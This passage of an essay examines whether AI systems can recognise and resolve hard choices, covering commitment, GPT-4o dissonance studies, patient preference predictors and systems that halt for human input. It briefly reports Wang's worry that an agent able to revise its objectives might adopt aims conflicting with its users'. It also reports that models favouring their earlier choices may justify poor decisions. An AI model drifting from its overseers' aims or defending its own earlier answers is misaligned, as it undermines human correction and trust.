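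Promises work in a similar way. If you promise to help a friend move house on Saturday, you have a reason to turn up that you didn't have before you promised. Philosophers call the ability to create such reasons or duties a *normative power*. Your friend might predict with certainty that you will promise, but you don't owe her your help until you do. Similarly, a model might predict the student's commitment perfectly, but the prediction would not create the reason that his commitment would.

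One difficulty is that a promise gives someone else a claim on you, whereas the student could apparently cancel a commitment to himself whenever it became inconvenient. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) raise two more in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*. People can use normative powers even when no options are on a par, for instance by promising to do what they already had sufficient reason to do. A commitment can also lead to new hard choices, since someone who commits to one option may later face a better version of the other.

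Villiger thinks that an AI system could help people commit. Someone choosing between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher might realise, while talking to a language model, that she wants to be a person who takes responsibility for others' well-being. Or she might read in the model's output that philosophers pursue truth regardless of its usefulness, and adopt that as her reason. Villiger accepts that simply doing what the model recommends would not be committing. The person has to recognise something in the text as a reason and endorse it. This is plausible, but the model could still bias the choice. If it consistently describes medicine more vividly than philosophy, more people may endorse reasons for becoming physicians, and each will feel that they chose freely.

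### Why current systems can pick but not resolve

Wang explains resolving a hard choice as a change in a person's objectives, without appealing to will-based reasons. People moderate their desires, reconsider their ends and reorder their priorities until they prefer one option.

An engineer can easily make an agent select something. The agent with two reward models, which gave cost weights of 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, found Lisbon and Barcelona incommensurable. The engineer could have it toss a coin, or delete the first model so that it prefers Lisbon. Wang counts neither as resolving the choice, because the preference has to come from deliberation in which the agent itself develops.

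Some systems already modify their own reward functions to a limited extent. Wang replies that people designed the higher-level rules for these modifications, and that the modifications serve the designers' purposes. Wang takes it as a fact that no current system can change its objectives as autonomously as people do, but admits that it is difficult to prove that no such system exists.

Laitinen and Sahlgren reach a similar conclusion about Chang's proposal. They argue that a robot has no will to exercise and no personal authority, so even if it ends up doing one thing rather than another, its choice does not create a reason the way a promise does. They then ask whether people could make the commitment for the robot.

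A designer could program a robot always to take one of two options that are on a par, but then the robot would not recognise the choice as hard. Laitinen and Sahlgren also doubt that a designer has the standing to commit on behalf of others. They compare the designer to someone who tries to make a meeting's decision before the meeting takes place. Someone who rigs a voting machine exercises power over the result but doesn't cast the citizens' votes for them.

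Users have a better claim to decide, but the more independently a robot acts, the less its choices are theirs. Users could enter their values in advance, but those values would not settle every case. A delivery robot could stop and phone its owner, though it would then no longer be fully autonomous.

The new hard choices that Laitinen and Sahlgren predict are easy to produce in the two-model agent. Suppose it narrows its range of weights on cost from 0.4–0.6 to 0.55–0.6. Lisbon, with scores of 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, now beats Barcelona, with 5 and 8, under both weights. If Barcelona's cost score rises to 5.8, the results are:

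| Weight on cost | Lisbon | Cheaper Barcelona | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6.65 | 6.79 | Barcelona |
| 0.6 | 6.80 | 6.68 | Lisbon |

The choice is hard again. The agent could narrow the range further each time this happened, but it would eventually be left with a single set of weights. It would then be an ordinary optimiser, and no choice would be hard for it. To keep resolving hard choices as people do, it would also need a way to become less sure of its priorities.

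### Do people's preferences change when they choose?

A model could learn to imitate how people resolve hard choices only if its training data recorded them doing so. Psychologists have done a lot of research that looks relevant. In 1956, Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice paradigm, in which participants rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating typically rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of having acted against one's preferences, which people reduce by changing those preferences.

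M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in 2010 that this design can produce the shift even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a tourist rates both Lisbon and Barcelona 7 out of 10. Ratings are imprecise, and her true liking is 6.5 for Lisbon and 7.5 for Barcelona. If she has to choose, she picks Barcelona 80 per cent of the time. Whichever city she chooses, her second ratings will average 6.5 for Lisbon and 7.5 for Barcelona.

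If she chose Barcelona, her rating of the chosen city has risen by half a point and her rating of the rejected one has fallen by half a point, so the gap has shifted one point in favour of her choice. If she chose Lisbon, the gap has shifted one point against her choice. The average shift is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.6 points towards the chosen city. This shift appears because her choice revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed, even though choosing did not change her mind.

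*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) demonstrated the problem by simulating an experiment 10,000 times, each with ten participants and 80 items. Every participant's true preferences stayed fixed, but the chosen items still ended up with higher ratings than the rejected ones. The shift was also larger for difficult choices than for easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so researchers can't rule out the selection effect by comparing difficult and easy choices.

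A better control is to have another group rate everything twice before choosing. Their choices can't have caused any difference between the two ratings, so only a larger shift in the group that chose before its second rating would be evidence that choosing changes preferences. In the example, both groups would show a shift of 0.6. Izuma and Murayama conclude that researchers should stop using the original design and re-establish the earlier findings. They note that some newer experiments avoid the flaw and still report a shift, though they don't find all of them convincing.

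But even a genuine shift would not show that anyone had resolved a hard choice. The shift comes after the choice, whereas someone who resolves a hard choice forms the preference before choosing. The student could toss a coin, leave for England and gradually persuade himself that he was right to go, which would be rationalisation. Researchers have also reported the shift in four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys. Those studies used the design that Chen and Risen criticised, but if the effect in monkeys is real, it probably doesn't depend on the kind of deliberation Wang has in mind.

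The shift may not last, either. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, reviews two earlier experiments. In one, the changes in people's ratings of books persisted half an hour after the choice. In the other, people's ratings of jobs were unchanged immediately after the choice, favoured the rejected job after four minutes and the chosen one after 15, and had returned to their original levels after 90 minutes.

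*Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language* (2025) comes closer to decisions that matter. Participants described a recent difficult decision and what they had considered. They then rated their preferences about jobs, chose a job in a task designed to make them compromise, and rated their preferences again. The researchers modelled whether each person's preferences moved towards the chosen job. Written descriptions could give a model some of the deliberation that ratings leave out. But the difference between the two sets of ratings would also include the selection effect, and participants wrote about a different decision from the job choice.

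To record people resolving a hard choice, researchers would have to apply the small improvement test twice before they choose, once before they deliberate and once after. On Monday, the student should be undecided even if the researchers slightly improve either option. By Friday, he should prefer England even if they slightly improve staying. The researchers would also have to check that he had learned no new facts, and interview other students twice without asking them to deliberate in between. A difference between the groups would be good evidence that deliberation creates preferences, though an epistemicist could still say that the students who deliberated had discovered which option was better. A model trained on enough of these interviews could probably learn when people tend to decide and what they say as they do.

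### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

Language models already show a shift resembling the human one. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to ignore the essay and rate him using its broad knowledge. The design follows a human experiment other than Brehm's, one in which people argue for a position they don't hold and often move towards it. They typically move more, or only move, when they believe they wrote the essay by choice.

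The main study used 900 conversations. In some, the prompt required GPT-4o to write a positive or a negative essay about Putin. In others, the prompt said that GPT-4o could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. GPT-4o rated Putin more favourably after positive essays than after negative ones, by 3.2 standard deviations when the essay was required and by 4.2 when the prompt offered a choice.

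A language model's output depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so a glowing essay could raise the later rating without any change of attitude. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result, especially as people usually change little when they have no choice. But they argue that this explanation doesn't predict a larger effect when the prompt offers a choice. They also had Claude 3.5 assess the essays, and differences in quality or positivity did not account for the result. They conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human self, but say the effect is most likely a kind of mimicry and not a sign of consciousness.

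In their critique, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues argue that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. They found that positive and negative essays affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written them. This weakens the claim that authorship matters, but it doesn't by itself explain why offering a choice increased the effect. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence, and repeat that they claimed only mimicry.

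*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, which tested whether models stick to answers they have already given. The researchers asked models for the latitudes of cities and then let them answer again, usually after advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma 3 12B changed 13 per cent of its answers when it could see its first answer and 33 per cent when it could not. The researchers compare this with *choice-supportive bias*, people's tendency to favour what they have already chosen.

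None of these results shows a model resolving a hard choice. A city's latitude is a fact, and the Putin prompts steered GPT-4o towards one essay without asking it to weigh competing values. Lehr and colleagues had switched off ChatGPT's memory feature, so nothing carried over to the next conversation. By contrast, if the student came to care more about the fight, we would expect that to affect what he did the following week. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) treats the pattern as a fault, warning that models which favour their own choices may justify poor decisions in medicine and finance.

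### If a system revised its aims as people do

Wang distinguishes predicting a human pattern from deliberating, which suggests that a system could copy every sign of resolving a choice without resolving it. Functionalists would question this because they define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, not by what it is made of. On that view, a system that revises its aims as people do has resolved the choice.

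A model might generate the student's whole week, including the moment on Friday when he comes to care more about the fight, without its own aims changing. If someone then asked it to simulate a different student, the change on Friday would not affect the new simulation. Functionalists can agree that such a model has only described a resolution.

An agent with several reward models is a harder case. It might generate considerations on both sides, narrow its range of weights in response, and act on the new range from then on. It would then have a preference it lacked before, without having received any new information. Wang could object that the agent's designers wrote the procedure for their own purposes. But parents and schools also shape how children deliberate, often for their own purposes, and those children can still resolve hard choices as adults. Their ability to come to reject those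 purposes seems to be what matters. An agent that could revise its weights, but never the rule for revising them, would have some of this independence, though much less than most people have.

Wang also argues that no AI responds to practical reasons. A human driver and a well-designed self-driving car would both refuse to take a 50 per cent risk of killing a pedestrian to arrive slightly earlier. Wang says only the driver refuses for a reason, because acting for a reason requires intentionality (roughly, having thoughts that are about something), which no known AI has. Functionalists would reply that intentionality requires only the right internal organisation, so Wang would need a further argument against them. Wang also considers it counterproductive to judge AI by a definition of hard choices based on practical reason. If so, it is unclear why an AI would have to respond to practical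 reasons to resolve a hard choice.

The functionalist reply is less effective against Chang's account, because a normative power depends on a person's standing as well as on what goes on inside them. Someone who does everything a chairperson does can't close the meeting if nobody appointed them. Similarly, a machine might go through every step of committing without creating a reason. A functionalist could answer that standing is a social role, which people could decide to give to machines. But people would still have to make that decision themselves, however much data they had about a machine's behaviour.

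A machine may also resolve a hard choice without resolving it for the person it acts for. If a booking agent comes to give more weight to architecture and chooses Barcelona, the tourist who has to take the trip may be as undecided as before.

### Whether to build such a system

Wang gives three reasons for caution. One is that an agent that can change its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours. Resolving a choice requires only changes within certain limits, but Wang thinks the line between this and full autonomy may be very fine. The line is easy to draw for the booking agent, whose weight on cost can only vary between 0.4 and 0.6, but it would be much harder to draw for a system whose aims are described in words.

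Some decisions about which value comes first should perhaps belong to people, even if machines could make them. A system whose objectives changed would also be harder to understand. An inspector who examined a hospital's allocation software in March might find that it had different priorities in June.

A system could pass a hard choice to a person or pick at random. Wang sees a reason to want it to resolve the choice instead only if neither alternative is suitable. For example, people can't take over every hard choice that arises for a self-driving car, and a coin toss may be inappropriate when the stakes are high.

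Wang suggests that accountability might also favour resolving. A random pick breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and what it does, which partly releases the agent from responsibility. If we want to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, they will have to resolve those choices. Wang admits that this condition is doubtful, since most philosophers seem sceptical that machines can be accountable. Accountability is also a weak reason to build such an agent now, because a hospital that uses a lottery is still responsible for deciding to use one.

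Trust is another possible benefit. Wang says we would find Sartre's student less trustworthy if he formed a preference easily, and might feel the same about an AI that never found a choice hard. But an agent could address much of that concern by recognising hard choices, even if it could not resolve them.

Wang reaches no verdict. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a robot might treat the options in a hard choice as good enough and toss a coin, which seems fine for a delivery robot with two possible routes. The case for a system that revises its own objectives would be strongest where lives are at stake and there is no time to reach a person. Chang would reject a coin toss even there, on the grounds that a hard choice calls for commitment, but a machine can't commit if Laitinen and Sahlgren are right.

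## Whose responses to copy, and with what authority

A hospital that trains software on people's answers about who should get a kidney has to choose whose answers to use, and a patient who doesn't get one may ask what gave those people the right to decide. Wang sees this as the third obstacle to training AI on labelled hard choices. If only a few experts can tell incommensurable options from equal ones, a system trained on their labels would not represent everyone else or have democratic legitimacy.

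### Experts for the categories, the public for the judgments

Representation and legitimacy need different remedies. A random sample of 4,000 adults would represent the public, but answering a paid survey doesn't give them the authority to decide who gets a kidney. An elected health minister has some of that authority, but may not resemble the public at all.

Experts can define the categories and leave the judgments to the public. Doctors decide what counts as high blood pressure, for example, but they diagnose it from the patient's own reading. Similarly, survey respondents can judge which patient has the stronger claim, and whether an extra year of life would settle it, without needing the word "incommensurable", which the researcher applies to their answers. This addresses much of the worry about representation, because the judgments still come from the public.

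The experts would still have some power, since they choose the size of the bonus. If one extra year of life leaves people undecided about 30 per cent of pairs, five extra years might leave them undecided about only 10 per cent. The experts can at least publish their choice so that others can object.

Experts set technical standards all the time, and few people want a vote on the strength of a bridge, but a parliament usually decides what the standards are for and can overrule the engineers. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) look at the European Commission's proposal for regulating AI, which relied on "harmonised standards" and gave providers some discretion over the precise technical solutions. They find it unclear how such standards could reconcile the needs of different users.

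Their doubt applies to hard choices. Suppose a standard required allocation software to refer hard choices to a doctor. A company could comply with an ensemble whose weights run from 0.45 to 0.55, or with one whose weights run from 0.3 to 0.7. The second would refer many more patients. The range of weights therefore determines how often a doctor considers a case, even though it looks like a technical setting. This makes the comparison with bridges convincing for decisions about how to measure people's judgments, but much less so for decisions about how much their values should count.

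Wang also uses experts as a benchmark in a thought experiment where all ethics experts agree that no exact set of weights is correct and that a certain choice is hard. An AI that can't identify the choice as hard is then misaligned with them. The example is meant to set moral disagreement aside, so it doesn't contradict the worry about elites. But it assumes that the experts are right, and a developer would have to defend that assumption to the public.

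### Whether the answers deserve copying

Even a perfectly representative set of answers might be a bad thing to copy. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a February 2025 talk in which Chang argued that preferences differ from values. She criticised "values proxies", which are measurable stand-ins for something we value. For example, a hiring algorithm might favour applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff, which could mark people down merely because they differ demographically from that staff. Chang thinks such proxies can produce impressive short-term results but will fail across a wide range of circumstances.

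What people say about a choice is also a proxy for whether it is hard. Imagine a hiring panel in 1960 that is torn between an excellent woman and a mediocre man. The panel's indecision is real, and a model could predict it accurately, but the choice isn't hard, because the woman is the better candidate. More data from the panel would only capture its prejudice more precisely. People can also make the opposite mistake and feel no difficulty about a choice that ought to trouble them.

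Chang proposes instead that AI should mostly process facts about value directly, in small systems that each specialise in one kind of normative problem. But engineers would need a source for those facts. People's considered judgments would be better evidence than their raw preferences, though those judgments can also be prejudiced.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that expected utility theory can't tell us which preferences are morally acceptable. They think everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate and agree on norms suited to its social role, and that the system should follow those norms. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They think learning a reward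 function from people is suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another.

This would affect kidney allocation. Most respondents favour the lighter drinker, and a model trained on their choices would do the same. The stakeholders might still agree that the hospital should ignore drinking because punishing people is not its job. The respondents might accept that norm too, since people's own preferences can differ from what they think a hospital may do.

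Wang replies that this solution is "blocked", because role-specific norms produce hard choices too. Everyone might agree, for instance, that a hospital should save as many years of life as it can and favour those who have waited longest. If one patient would gain more years and the other has waited longer, those norms can still leave the hospital with a hard choice.

That seems right, but norms can also cover cases where other norms give no answer. If a jury can't agree, the law may provide for a new trial, which gives the court a way to proceed without settling whether the defendant is guilty. Stakeholders could similarly agree that the hospital should hold a lottery or convene a committee whenever neither patient has the stronger claim. This wouldn't resolve the choice in Wang's sense, and the software would still have to recognise which cases are hard, but the hospital would have an answer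 that people had authorised.

Wang also says that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat incommensurability as bounded rationality. This seems a little unfair, since they argue that rational agents need not follow expected utility theory, and Completeness is one of that theory's axioms.

Negotiating norms takes too long for people to do it in every case. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate what the people affected would agree to, using methods that need fewer resources. It assumes that such agreements aim at mutual benefit, defined by preferences or welfare, but acknowledges other possible aims, such as finding a solution nobody could reasonably reject. The choice of aim matters because, if a single number measures mutual benefit, one of any two policies must be better or the two must be equal, and no choice between them can be hard.

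### When stakeholders disagree

Dobbe and colleagues think hard choices arise while people are still designing a system. They take Chang's idea of parity, which describes one person weighing options, and apply it to a group of people with different interests and unequal power. They conclude that such hard choices are "inherently political".

This changes the meaning of "hard choice", because two camps that each firmly favour a different patient would now face one, even if nobody in either camp thinks the patients are on a par. Wang keeps such disagreement separate from incommensurability, but a kidney program would probably face both.

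Dobbe and colleagues are more persuasive about the decisions developers make before collecting any data, such as whom a system serves, which features it represents, what it optimises and how people will oversee it. A childless patient might object that the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues shouldn't have mentioned dependents, but respondents could only choose a patient or ask for a coin flip, so this objection would never enter the data. That is a different problem from averaging, which can hide disagreement among recorded answers.

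Dobbe and colleagues call such an objection *dissent*, feedback that lies outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges the basis of the system. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they regard dissent as the form of feedback particular to modern democracies. They want developers to give stakeholders commitments about how a system will operate and ways to contest it.

Dobbe and colleagues consider other kinds of feedback incomplete. Developers who learn people's preferences assume there is an answer to discover. People can also refuse a system altogether, as some critics of facial recognition do. Refusal protects values the system would ignore, but Dobbe and colleagues say it is an open question whether refusal alone leads to anything more just.

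Their framework has no rule for deciding who wins if patients' groups still disagree after everyone has been heard. A legislature or a health authority would have to decide. But patients would then know whom to blame and perhaps whom to vote against, unlike when an engineer makes the decision by choosing which columns of a spreadsheet to use.

### Predicting what one patient would have wanted

A system that makes decisions for one person seems to avoid these problems, because it can copy that person's own responses. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married 26-year-old whose heart stops at home. She survives with a severe brain injury, and after six months doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state. They ask her family whether to continue feeding her artificially.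 She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two principles that guide such decisions. Under *substituted judgment*, the family tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Under the *best interests* standard, they choose whatever most promotes the patient's well-being. Families find substituted judgment very difficult. According to Earp and colleagues, when it is medically unclear which treatment is right, relatives identify a person's preference only slightly more often than chance, even under ideal research conditions.

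Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014, though *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea back to 2007. Researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical treatments and work out how the answers vary with age, sex, religion and other characteristics. If most women like S would refuse artificial feeding, the program would predict that she would too.

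Critics object that this fails to respect her autonomy even if the prediction is accurate, because it ignores her own values and reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised predictor called the P4. They would fine-tune a language model on material such as her emails, blog posts, health records and questionnaire answers. People could also play games that make them trade one health outcome against another. Engineers could give the medical records more weight than her shopping history by training the model on them for more rounds.

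Two predictors can be equally accurate and still treat people very differently. Suppose 70 of 100 women like S would refuse feeding and 30 would want it. A population predictor that knows only what these women have in common predicts refusal for all of them. It is right 70 times, and every one of its errors affects a woman in the minority. Now suppose a personalised predictor is right about 70 per cent of each group:

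| | Population predictor | Personalised predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Errors about the 70 who would refuse feeding | 0 | 21 |
| Errors about the 30 who would want feeding | 30 | 9 |

Someone with unusual values is much more likely to get a correct prediction from the personalised predictor. But it would be wrong about 21 women whose predictions would have been right without the personal data.

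Evidence about real predictors is limited. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two of the P4's critics, later helped develop a predictor. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) summarises the results. The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, one on data likely to be in health records, and one on richer information about personal preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted participants' choices better than their partners did.

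Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite this as evidence that a P4 is feasible. It also supports Rid and Wendler's original idea, since the demographic model beat the partners too. The 70.6 per cent figure is less impressive if most people wanted the same thing. If 65 per cent wanted resuscitation, for example, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 65 per cent of the time.

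Other evidence suggests that a person's own answers help. Dickerson and colleagues fitted small networks to 20 kidney decisions by each person, and the networks correctly predicted 82 per cent of that person's other forced choices. But those were answers to the same kind of question. Inferring S's wishes about artificial feeding from her emails would be harder, and a model might instead reproduce the views most common in the text it was first trained on.

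Some critics doubt that a program can respect patients without understanding their reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that it is useful to know whether your grandfather would want treatment even if you don't know why. A P4 could also show the family evidence to assess. In their example, it finds an email in which a man named John says he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* is less optimistic and proposes a different AI tool.

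### What the patient's records can't settle

It is unclear what such a program should predict. In a post for BMJ, the developers of another resuscitation predictor ask whether to train it on the instruction in a patient's file or on what the patient would have wanted. Doctors may have entered the instruction without learning what the patient would have wanted. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictions against the answers of healthy people imagining themselves ill, but nobody can check the prediction for a patient like S.

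Her values might also have changed. A young person may say that life without legs wouldn't be worth living. But as an interviewee told the Harvard Gazette (2025), some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it, even with quadriplegia. A P4 that accurately copied the earlier statement could mislead the family about what the patient would come to think.

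S might also have found this choice hard. Earp and colleagues note that there is often no medically superior option, and that the decision depends on how the patient would weigh length of life against quality of life. If she would have been torn, she had no preference for the program to find. The program might still give a 55 per cent chance that she would choose feeding, and her husband might reasonably take this for a slight preference.

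The P4 is also supposed to estimate how certain she would have been and how strong her preference was. That would help, but someone can be certain that neither option is better, so uncertainty isn't quite the right thing to measure. A developer would need examples of S answering "neither" and still answering "neither" when one option is slightly improved, and few people's emails contain such examples.

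It might be more useful to predict whom she would have wanted to decide. Earp and colleagues include such "process" preferences in their proposal. If S would have trusted her husband with a close decision, the family has a reason to let him make it, even though her treatment preferences are unsettled.

Using personal data doesn't remove the question of authority either. Earp and colleagues would ideally get the patient's permission in advance, and otherwise a relative's. S's relatives disagree, so whoever chose the training data might influence the result. For example, her parents could hand over letters that her husband has never seen.

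Two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, offer the best answer to this problem, and Earp and colleagues welcome their suggestion. A P4 could draft an advance directive while the person is still well, for her to correct and approve. It could prompt her to say whether a slightly better chance of recovery would change her mind and, if not, who should decide. A mistaken prediction would then matter much less, because the approved document would record her own decision.

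In October 2025, experts told Ars Technica (*Should an AI copy of you help decide*) that no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate, though the researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad was taking the first steps towards a pilot in the United States. Earp and colleagues said in April 2026 that they had not yet completed a detailed prototype of their own.

### Stopping to ask a human

S can't answer questions, but in many hard choices there is somebody to ask. Chang thinks it is too late to insist that machines only advise people, since banks' algorithms already decide who gets a mortgage. She proposes instead that machines should recognise hard choices. As Wang quotes her, a machine facing one should "halt its processing and await human input".

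In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in Cherwell, the interviewer asked Chang whether an AI that doesn't recognise hard choices would make bad decisions only in those cases. Chang disagreed, and compared AI to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor. Medicine isn't a bad choice, but a child who always obeyed would become the person her parents wanted. Kozlovski (2023) similarly argues in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* that people who delegate hard choices to AI give up authorship of their lives, however much data the system has.

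The effect could be large if many people used the same system. Suppose 1,000 students are torn between law and graphic design. On their own, they might split roughly evenly. If a career app scores law 0.1 points higher and they all follow it, there will be 1,000 lawyers and no designers. No student has taken a worse career, but a tiny and perhaps meaningless difference in score has determined what all of them do.

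Chang leads a research project on machines that avoid this. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes it as a one-year project using simplified "toy" models, with a grant from the British research funder UKRI. One planned use is recruitment. If two candidates are on a par, the program would prompt the hiring committee to clarify which values matter most, and the answer would shape both that decision and the algorithm's later ones. The team is also prototyping an app that takes people through the values at stake in a personal choice and invites them to commit to an option.

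Wang objects that people often build these systems to avoid making the choices themselves. A car's planning software selects a path at every time step, which at ten steps a second would mean 36,000 selections an hour. Even if only one in 1,000 was hard, the car would interrupt its driver 36 times an hour, and the time to decide would often have passed before the driver understood the question. Wang says the same problem probably arises in algorithmic trading, healthcare and war.

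This is a strong objection to a general rule that machines must always stop, but not to the recruitment program, since a hiring committee can usually wait. Wang recommends concentrating on cases where decisions are neither very frequent nor very fast. The objection applies more to another project involving Chang, still at an early stage, which would help senior military commanders recognise and navigate hard choices in war games and real operations. A commander may have a week to think about a campaign but only a few seconds to respond to a missile.

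Medicine also includes both kinds of decision. *Patient preference predictors revisited* discusses severe brain injuries, where doctors may have to act quickly, whereas S's family had six months before the question of feeding arose. The paper criticises existing models for ignoring time, setting and relationships.

When there is no time to ask people, they can sometimes decide in advance. In the liver transplant study that Wang describes, each policy is a complete rule, so once officials have chosen one, a computer can rank the candidates as soon as an organ arrives. The hard choice is between policies, and officials can take months over it and consult patients. Something similar could work for self-driving cars if regulators decided how a car should distribute risk between its passengers and other people. They wouldn't foresee every case, but they have more standing to make that decision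 than an engineer adjusting weights.

An answer given in advance can also be applied too widely. Suppose the hiring committee favours reliability over originality for one job, and the program applies this to the next 50 vacancies without asking again. The members may have meant their answer only for that job. A sensible program would tell them how widely it would apply their answer. Even then, it would consult only the committee, though the decision affects the applicants most.

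### Trusting an agent that never hesitates

Wang expects people to distrust an AI agent that never finds a choice hard. This distrust may seem odd because, as Wang admits, we have long been happy to rely on ordinary computer programs that can't identify hard choices. For example, people trust a satnav even though it never finds it hard to choose between two routes.

Wang plausibly attributes the difference to AI agents often being more general and less closely supervised. A satnav's user knows that it compares journey times and can ignore it to take the scenic road. But someone who asks an agent to arrange care for her elderly father may not notice that it has traded his independence for his safety, so she has good reason to want it to stop before making that trade-off.

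Hesitation is easy to fake, however. Dickerson and colleagues' fine-tuned language models learned to ask for a coin flip, but often did so in the wrong cases. A patient who saw such a model hesitate might trust it more without good reason. Before relying on such a model, a hospital should check whether it hesitates over cases that people find hard and stops when one option becomes clearly better.

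### Who answers for a random pick

An agent that identifies a hard choice may still have to act without asking anyone. Wang notes that picking at random is fast, takes few resources and is perhaps fair, but thinks we could hold the agent itself accountable only if it resolved the choice.

This seems too strong even for people. A head teacher who tosses a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben gets the last place on a school trip can't explain why Ana won. But Ben's parents can still ask why the teacher used a coin and why only those two pupils were in the draw. If another pupil had a much better claim to the place, the fairness of the coin doesn't justify leaving that pupil out.

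A hospital could answer similar questions about its software. Inspectors can check whether the draw is fair, because in 400 fair tosses between two patients, the first-listed patient should win about 180 to 220 times in 95 per cent of audits. It is harder to check whether those 400 cases belonged in a lottery. With a wide enough range of weights, the software would classify almost every choice as hard, and the hospital could avoid defending any decision about who deserved a kidney. The hospital should therefore have to publish the range, say who approved it and record why each case fell within it.

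Someone must also be able to stop the system. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that would represent people's values in planning their future medical care. The two main risks they identify are that users may expect too much of the agents and that nobody may be clearly accountable for when an agent starts acting and when it must stop. S would have needed to settle both before she collapsed, because afterwards she could not correct or switch off an agent that spoke for her.
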